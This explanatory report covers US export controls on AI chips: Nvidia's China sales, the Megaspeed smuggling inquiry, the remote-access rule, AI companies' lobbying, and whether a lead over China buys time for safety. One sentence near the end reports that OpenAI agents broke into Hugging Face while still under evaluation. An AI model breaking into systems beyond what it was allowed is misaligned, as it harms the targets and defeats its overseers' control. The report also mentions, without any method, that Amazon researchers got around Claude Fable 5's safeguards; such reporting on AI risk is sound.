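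If that last claim is true, Nvidia's private position was very different from Huang's public statement that "America's national security comes first". But both accusers are anonymous, and Nvidia describes Teter as forthright and respectful.

### Megaspeed and the November crisis

Huang's argument for selling within limits depends on those limits working. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has become the main test of whether they do. It has data centres in Malaysia, and in two years it spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips, according to The Tech Portal. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had smuggled some of them to China, and Singapore is investigating too. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

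Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports of affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials link to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information. (The two are not related.)

On 17 November Nvidia announced it had stopped sending licensed chips to China, and its chairman said the board did not plan to bring Huang back. Five days later Trump called for his return. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, after an assessment that involved senior government officials. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law and did not consider him a security risk, as Orton reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). An independent investigation is still examining whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him,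 according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

Nvidia gave no reason for halting the shipments. It had argued for years that such sales served the country, so the halt suggests that it cared more about calming regulators, or that Beijing's restrictions had left it little business to lose.

Huang's denial about smuggling covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it could be true even if large numbers of chips reached China. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. He had gone further in November 2025, when he told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion", a statement that senators read back to him, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

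The dates also conflict. Huang told the Senate that Teter had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list in June 2025, but a day earlier Teter had given the date as October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that build servers with its chips about the listing, in which case they could have kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped.

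### Teter's testimony about the licence conditions

In his interview on 2 December, Teter also described how BIS had drafted the conditions for H200 sales. Early in 2026 Kessler sent him the proposed security conditions. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and the companies suggested edits. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call between US agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position.

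Regulators often consult the businesses they regulate, and buyers can point out conditions that nobody could meet. But some of these conditions were meant to stop Chinese buyers from misusing the chips, so the companies were commenting on safeguards against themselves. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the changes they proposed.

The Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as intermediaries for H200 sales. When lawmakers mentioned reports that the firms might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted inside China. It matters a great deal to the licensing system, because BIS approves a sale to a particular buyer, and its approval means little if that buyer can pass the chips to an army laboratory.

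This account comes from a summary by the committee's Republican majority, which wants tighter controls. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, also criticized Nvidia, saying that it "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

On 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, BIS released a rule on remote access. Older controls mainly covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips could rent time on them in a Southeast Asian data centre. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to a restricted company. The restriction covers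 any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

To turn this threshold into chips, start with Nvidia's H100. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. Nvidia advertises twice as many operations for the H100, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, and TPP excludes that speedup. The limit is also about 750 for the H200, which has the same TPP, but only about 330 for the newer B200.

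DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which also have the same TPP as the H100. The threshold is a little over a third of that capacity. A Chinese company could still rent enough below the threshold to run many services or train a smaller model, but a frontier developer would quickly exceed it.

A data-centre company can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The exporter must also find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS will presume the exporter knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, is exempt if the company files a report.

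The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if they report their shipments monthly. A similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing more computing than it permits have 90 days from then to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS also claims that its older rules applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips, and it has invited companies that broke those rules to report themselves.

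Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would hurt the United States. Its case is better for renting chips than for selling H200s, because the US government can end a Chinese company's rental of chips in Malaysia by changing a rule, while chips already delivered to Shenzhen would keep working. If the aim is to keep China dependent, renting is safer. But renting also gave Chinese developers access to Blackwell chips, which BIS would not let them buy, and developers keep the models they train on rented chips after the rental ends.

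## AI developers and cloud companies on export controls

Export controls on AI chips reduce Nvidia's sales, but they can benefit American companies that buy the chips. The controls hold back Chinese competitors that would have used the chips, and they may leave more chips for American buyers.

Banning chip exports to China leaves more chips for American buyers only if supply is limited. Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia may send China up to half as many H200s as it sells in the United States, so Chinese buyers could take up to a third of those sold in the two countries. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) puts that limit at nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If Nvidia can't get more chips made, some of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to American buyers, and the added demand also raises prices. If chips are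 plentiful, a ban only slows American buyers' Chinese competitors.

Cloud companies also build data centres all over the world, so they favour strict export rules for China but not for countries such as Malaysia or Poland, where such rules make it harder for them to build. The GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers first, suited them in both respects. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence. A foreign cloud company building in the same country might still have had to apply for a licence and wait.

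### What six companies have asked for

The table covers the main American developers and cloud companies. Most of the positions date from 2025, when the government was deciding what to do about the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's worldwide licensing system for chips.

| Company | Stated position | Stated reason | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment for China | An authoritarian state must not lead in AI | Competes with Chinese developers and needs chips |
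| OpenAI | Keep the diffusion rule's tiers and the bar on China, but give more countries easy access | Spread American AI and protect the US lead | Competes with Chinese developers and wants customers and data centres abroad |
| Google | Supported the rule's security aims but called its burden on cloud companies disproportionate | The rule could hurt American competitiveness | Runs data centres worldwide, designs its own chips and has invested in Anthropic |
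| Microsoft | Remove the rule's limits on chip numbers for friendly countries; pass the GAIN AI Act | Friendly countries would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers | Buys Nvidia chips and builds data centres abroad |
| Amazon | Pass the GAIN AI Act | The bill's aim of protecting supply for American buyers | Buys Nvidia chips, designs its own and has invested in Anthropic |
| Meta | No export limits on open-weight models | Such limits would leave the field to Chinese models | Has released open-weight models and sells advertising to Chinese exporters |

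AI developers and cloud companies disagree about some export controls despite their shared rivalry with China. Microsoft complained in February 2025 that the diffusion rule limited sales to countries such as Switzerland and Poland, while Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. Anthropic trained its models mainly in American data centres, so limits on chips elsewhere would have had little effect on it.

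Amazon and Microsoft took a commercial risk by supporting the GAIN AI Act, because they depend on Nvidia for chips. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, citing the Wall Street Journal, calls this a rare public split. But both companies stood to gain from the bill, so their support doesn't show how much they worry about Chinese military power.

### Amodei's answer to DeepSeek

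In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to leading American models on some tests and had apparently cost far less to train. Some commentators concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei replied that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, with an argument in four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold every year. DeepSeek had roughly followed this trend, with a model close to American ones from seven to ten months earlier.
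2. Developers spend the savings on training stronger models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce their need for chips.
3. AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will need millions of chips, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade, but hardly ten or a hundred billion. Well-enforced controls can therefore keep China from getting millions of chips.

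If the controls worked, only the United States and its allies would have such AI at first, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. Amodei feared that if the controls failed, China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead.

The argument explains why one impressive Chinese model doesn't refute export controls, but it depends heavily on the third step. If developers find a way to build such a system with a few tens of thousands of chips, smugglers could supply enough. Evidence so far supports the fourth step fairly well. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei thought smugglers couldn't easily hide that much, and investigators did find it.

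### Nvidia's charge of manipulating regulators

In April 2025 Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule. It wanted a lower limit on the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could get without a licence, because smugglers could split a large order into small ones. It also wanted more money for enforcement. Anthropic's examples of smuggling included chips hidden in fake baby bumps and chips packed with live lobsters.

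Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics. Nvidia also said that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" and should compete through innovation.

Nvidia was right that an AI server is too large to hide under a dress, but the Supermicro charges concern servers, so size did not make smuggling impossible. Nvidia's accusation about regulators is weaker, because Anthropic had submitted its views openly during a government review, and Nvidia lobbied the same officials to get rid of the same rule. The accusation has some force only if Anthropic asked for the rule in order to hurt competitors and invented the security reason, which Nvidia didn't show.

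### Anthropic's case in the Senate

That December, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the company's case to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

Chhabra told the senators that China has more science graduates, far more factories, and plenty of electricity. In 2024, he said, it added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. The US government can do little about any of these advantages, but it can restrict chips, because American companies design the best ones and allied countries make the machines that produce them.

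He also disputed Huang's hope of making China dependent on American chips, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party wants other countries to depend on China and will buy foreign technology only until it can replace it. He praised the Trump administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China and urged it not to allow the H200 either. Trump approved H200 sales to China less than a week later.

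One of Chhabra's figures looks exaggerated. He testified that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies' designs were produced in "likely" a hundred times the quantity. Together, these figures would give the American side about 400 times as much new computing power. Five months later, Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's 2026 output at 4 percent of Nvidia's, a ratio of 25 to 1. The figures cover different years and companies, and not all American chips match the best one, but these differences hardly explain a sixteenfold gap. The American lead is still very large on the lower estimate.

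### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its fullest argument on export controls in May 2026. The company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028 and describes two scenarios for the competition with China at that point.

In the first scenario, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, restricted chip-making equipment and curbed unauthorised distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company reaches an important new capability in 2028, China doesn't have it until 2029 or 2030.

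In the second scenario, the United States has left these gaps open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses AI more widely than the United States and gains a military advantage despite its slightly weaker models. American chips help to serve customers in China, which frees Chinese chips for data centres that Huawei and Alibaba build abroad. This is the reverse of Huang's argument that a ban would make Huawei stronger in other countries.

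Anthropic supports export controls for both security and safety reasons. It argues that a Chinese lead in AI would help the Communist Party repress its citizens and strengthen its armed forces. It also claims that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models faster, without careful testing, and make governments afraid to regulate. Restricting China's access to chips is meant to solve both problems, so people concerned only about accidents can support the same policy as people concerned only about military power.

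The security argument works even if American companies use their whole lead to go faster, but the safety argument requires them to use some of it for precautions. Anthropic presents no evidence about how much of the lead they would use this way. It also expects a large American lead to make talks with China about safety more productive, though a country that is falling far behind might suspect that the talks are meant to keep it behind.

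Amodei makes a more modest safety case for the controls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He lists them with transparency laws and data collection as measures that "preserve optionality", meaning they keep choices open until governments understand AI better. This argument doesn't depend on predicting what will happen in 2028, but it still assumes that chips lost to China would be hard to take back.

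Anthropic's account of the controls is difficult to test. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" but estimates that the best American models are only "several months" ahead, and it attributes the small gap to smuggling, rented foreign chips and distillation. That may be correct, and executives at Chinese AI companies have themselves complained about a shortage of compute. But if a narrow gap is taken as proof that the controls leak, rather than that they don't work, no result would count against them. The November 2026 rule on renting chips offers a better test. If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers should fall further behind as the rule takes effect.

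### Lobbying against distillation

Export controls on chips are less effective if Chinese companies can copy the capabilities of models that American companies trained on those chips. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, which it calls "industrial espionage". It wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, and it wants American developers to be able to share information about it with one another and with the government.

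The campaign against Chinese distillation has been easier than the one over chips, since no large American company profits from it. OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation, the White House has published a memo on it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. OpenAI's lobbying filing for the third quarter of 2026 listed antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Such protection could help developers spot fraudulent customers they have in common, but a broad exemption could also help them coordinate against ordinary competitors.

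The developers have a commercial interest, because a company that distils their models can undercut them. OpenAI's position is also awkward, because it wants to train its models on copyrighted works without permission but objects when others train on its models' answers. The cases differ in that the Chinese companies allegedly lied about who they were and broke terms they had accepted. But authors whose books OpenAI used would probably say that it did not ask for their consent either.

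An American law would be hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing, but it might be more effective against intermediaries that resell access. Anthropic thinks chip controls would also help because distillation takes a good deal of compute.

### Does Anthropic mean it?

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone as far. Anthropic estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent.

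That was a real sacrifice, but it also protected Anthropic's business. Some of the excluded companies belonged to groups that develop competing models, and they could no longer use the accounts they lost to distill Anthropic's models. Export controls benefit Anthropic in a similar way. DeepSeek and Alibaba offer cheap models that limit what Anthropic can charge, and they would be weaker competitors with fewer chips.

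Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is a better test of whether Anthropic would change its views to please a partner. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's policy stayed the same. Chhabra testified against H200 sales two weeks later. In January Amodei compared selling such chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Khawam notes, and the May paper called for even tighter controls. The paper's tone was friendlier, however, and it put Nvidia first in a list of companies whose "incredible innovation" had built the American lead.

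Critics can answer that Nvidia's investment didn't change Anthropic's strongest commercial interest, which was in having weaker Chinese competitors. The episode is therefore evidence against the idea that investors can buy Anthropic's views. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic supports export controls because it fears China or because it dislikes competition, since either motive would lead it to the same policy. In June 2026 the government imposed an export control that hurt Anthropic itself, which is a better test of its motives.

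### Controls on Anthropic's own models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions and went to selected users. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

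On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use.

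Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody. It objected that the government had shown it only a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find these flaws without any bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is the company's account of the evidence, and the government hasn't published its side.

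The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This gave the government a say in Anthropic's future releases without a new law. Commerce also kept the right to bring the requirement back, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

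Anthropic's objection isn't necessarily hypocritical. In his essay, Amodei supports giving the government power to block a dangerous model, but only after an outside assessment, for four named kinds of risk, and with protection against arbitrary decisions. The June letter included no explanation or public assessment. BIS publishes performance thresholds for chips, so Nvidia can work out in advance which ones need a licence, while Anthropic learned of its restriction at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Still, a company can more easily accept a control when another company loses the sales, and it would be hard to tell a principled objection to the order from a commercial one.

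The government's motive is no clearer. It could have been retaliating against Anthropic, with which it was already in a dispute. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the H200 licences, thinks Anthropic's Mythos Preview model changed the administration's whole approach to AI in the spring. He offered no explanation for Jassy's call. Amazon sells its own models, but as a major investor in Anthropic and the host of its services, it also stood to lose from a shutdown.

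McGuire told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that he was struck by the contrast with chip policy. He said Canadians could not use the models, while loopholes still allowed the chips used to make such models to go to China.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress meanwhile tried to take some decisions about chips away from the Commerce Department. Brian Mast, the House Republican who later published the licence data, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act after Trump allowed H200 sales. The version of January 2026 treated chips in two ways, as Khawam explains:

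- For chips such as the H200, Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale to China or another "country of concern". Congress could then pass a resolution blocking it.
- For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwells, Commerce would have to refuse every licence. The same would apply to new chips designed to fall just under that limit, as Nvidia had done under earlier rules.

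The notification requirement would give Congress little power to stop a sale the president wanted, because he could veto a resolution against it and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The procedure comes from the law on arms exports, under which members have introduced about 300 such resolutions and never blocked a sale. The requirement would mainly publicize sales, which has some value because licences are otherwise secret.

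The bill would also have cancelled existing licences for these chips and exempted qualifying American cloud companies from some licence requirements outside the restricted countries. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have benefited from that exemption as long as they kept control of the chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. In the days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers had attacked it in similar words, two with the same typo. One of the influencers, Laura Loomer, called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast dismissed this as Nvidia's talking points for selling chips to China. Nobody has established who organised the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to them. David Sacks, the White House adviser, also opposed the bill because it would limit the president's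 authority.

### Into the defence bill

Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July senators added a version by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, after cutting its ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. They also added two related bills:

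- The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips they send abroad, to catch smugglers.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

The technology industry largely opposed all three bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website. In September Nvidia and AMD asked the Trump administration to press Congress to drop the OVERWATCH provisions and change the Chip Security Act. They argued that broad restrictions would drive China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Anthropic also lobbied on the OVERWATCH Act's export controls. Its filing doesn't state a position, though everything it had published on chips suggests support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed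 all three.

The White House endorsed none of the bills but helped shape them. It added provisions to the OVERWATCH Act targeting Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The provisions would put into law much of what BIS did by regulation in November.

The House had passed a defence bill without comparable chip provisions, so negotiators had to agree on a common text. The scandal around Huang helped supporters of the chip provisions. By the end of November, Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed adding chip restrictions. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three measures, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland reports in *US Congress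 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measures had changed little, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

Accounts differ on how long the chip ban would last. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe an updated version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Eastland later reported that the ban would last at least 18 months, as in the July version.

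Companies did win some concessions. An earlier draft of the MATCH Act would have stopped equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the new text would allow this with American permission. Nvidia made a concession of its own on chip tracking. An industry group it belongs to had called the technology untested and possibly infeasible, but days before Huang's hearing Nvidia announced that it would require overseas "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to install software that can report where its processors are.

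The OVERWATCH ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because Trump already keeps Blackwell chips out of China and the company has told investors to expect no revenue there. The ban would matter more as those chips age. Trump approved the H200 for China once Nvidia had a better chip to sell at home, and an 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would stop him from doing the same with Blackwell until the middle of 2028.

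## Does a lead over China buy time for safety?

Anthropic's safety case for export controls depends on three claims: that fewer chips will put Chinese developers further behind, that a longer lead will allow American developers to slow down, and that they will use the lead to be more cautious. The controls could widen the lead and still do nothing for safety if American developers don't slow down.

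Amodei wrote in September that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Amodei argues that if American developers slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers who have kept going will overtake them. He also thinks that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

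### How long is the lead?

Analysts usually measure the lead backward, by how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it can also be measured forward, by how long China would need to reach today's American level. The forward gap matters more for a slowdown, but estimating it requires forecasting chips, talent and much else, so most of the numbers in the debate are for the backward gap.

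Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a more recent Epoch comparison between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models. The gap for open-weight models differs somewhat from the gap between countries, because some open-weight models are American and Chinese companies keep some of their models private.

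A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk gives an estimate of how far behind China would be if it couldn't follow the United States closely. Amodei gave a figure in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic has described the lead it hopes for in 2028.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models and the best American ones | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
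| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the best models | 3 to 6 |
| Amodei | Chinese models and the best American ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 |
| ChinaTalk | China today | 6 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk | China without American advances to follow | 13 to 14 |
| Anthropic | The lead it hopes for in 2028 | 12 to 24 |

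Only the last two rows reach the year or two that Amodei wants, and neither describes the lead as it is.

Today's lead may be somewhat longer than estimated, because Epoch dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk suggests adding two months to account for this, although its headline figures don't include them.

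A month of lead is also worth more when progress is fast. In Gan's main scenario, developers make half their progress in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A country seven months behind would have made less than half of that total progress when the leader finished.

### How China keeps up with fewer chips

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, ChinaTalk reports. The institute estimated that distilling American models without permission has helped China catch up by about 6.5 months. Distillation helps China as much as having four times as many chips would, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

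The estimate is rough because it relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, and War on the Rocks warns that separating distillation from the other causes of China's progress would be complex. But the scale of the copying makes a large effect plausible. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic judged to be distillation. By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

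Distillation is only one way to benefit from being second. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. A follower can buy last year's training data at a fraction of the original price, copy proven methods, or steal secrets. It also learns from the leader what is possible. In another article, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

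American companies have started to hide their models' full reasoning, which is valuable training material. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around the defences. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see which files a model edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese developer can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning.

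### If American developers stood still

Drafting keeps China close behind, but it also makes an American slowdown less costly, since nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

On ChinaTalk's figures, if all American developers stopped today, Chinese developers would catch up after six or seven months by learning from the models already available. To go further, they would need their own research, which alone would have taken 13 or 14 months to reach the same point. They would therefore pull ahead only after a little more than a year, the low end of what Amodei wants.

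This extrapolation is probably too favourable to the United States, because a Chinese developer could use a copied model to speed up its own research. It still shows that China's pace can depend on America's, which David Sacks, the White House adviser, overlooks when he claims that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts".

Suppose that American companies had blocked all distillation of their models before they stopped development. Chinese developers would need 13 or 14 months to catch up, but they would pull ahead immediately afterwards. A crackdown on distillation thus delays China in matching today's best models, which matters for cyber attacks and misuse. It does much less to delay China in taking the lead, whereas cutting China's supply of chips delays both.

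### What would fewer chips add?

If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, as in the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of the ratio is worth roughly 3.25 months, because 16 is four doublings.

Rented foreign chips supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If China lost all the rented compute, America's compute advantage would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, adding 1.3 months to its lead. If China lost the smuggled chips as well, the total gain would be just under three months. That would be useful, but far short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, which also assumes other restrictions.

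National averages hide large differences between companies. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on foreign data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute. The large Chinese technology groups could use their stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no other business to fund them through a long delay.

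Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was expected in November and is already late, and one source said the new rules could push it into 2027. The delay may have other causes too, since the rule on renting chips is so new and gives existing data centres time to get permission. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to affect Chinese companies sooner than limits on compute, because the companies use American models' outputs mainly in post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular tasks. Limits on compute affect pretraining, the long and expensive run that gives a flagship model its basic abilities. The effect of the November rule may therefore not appear until the next generation of Chinese models.

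### Limiting what American developers can use

A ChinaTalk article examines two ways for the United States to slow down without an agreement with China. In one, the government limits American developers' inputs or methods, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate research. The article concludes that the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress.

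The table extends the earlier calculation to such a limit. It shows where the lead would eventually settle, first without any drafting, then if drafting still saved China 6.5 months, and finally if it closed half the gap:

| American compute kept | Advantage over China | Lead without drafting | Drafting saves 6.5 months | Drafting closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
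| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because a follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. Even so, a cut to a quarter would leave a lead so short that few American politicians would accept it.

The effect of a ban on automated research is harder to quantify. If AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving AI, a country that banned such research while its rival did not could fall behind faster than one would predict from any of these figures.

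Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead far less than either measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that their effect on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". It also describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and winning through factories, robots and weapons that use them. If China is following that strategy, a few months' difference between the two countries' best models matters less to either side.

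### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American developers keep building but test each model for longer before releasing it, for example by an extra six months. Chinese developers then must wait six months longer to learn from each new model, so their own models come out later too. The gap between the two countries' public models stays about the same, and the gap between China's best model and the best unreleased American one may grow.

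If drafting saves China about 6.5 months, American companies could hold models back for only about that long before Chinese developers would do better on their own. Each further month of delay would shorten the public lead by a month. The argument also assumes that most of the help comes from released models, but stolen secrets and gossip between researchers can reach China before a release.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) favours delaying releases and compares this with testing new drugs before they reach pharmacies. The comparison works for misuse by customers, but an AI model, unlike an experimental drug, can act outside the laboratory before anyone releases it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still undergoing evaluation. A held-back model can also help to build its successor, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that delaying releases isn't pacing, because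 capabilities grow as fast as before. Delaying releases therefore does little to prevent loss of control, although it protects the American lead better than other kinds of slowdown.

### What developers will do alone

America's lead over China gives its leading AI companies time to be cautious only if they slow down together. By Amodei's account, these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stopped for seven months on its own would fall behind its American competitors well before a Chinese company caught up.

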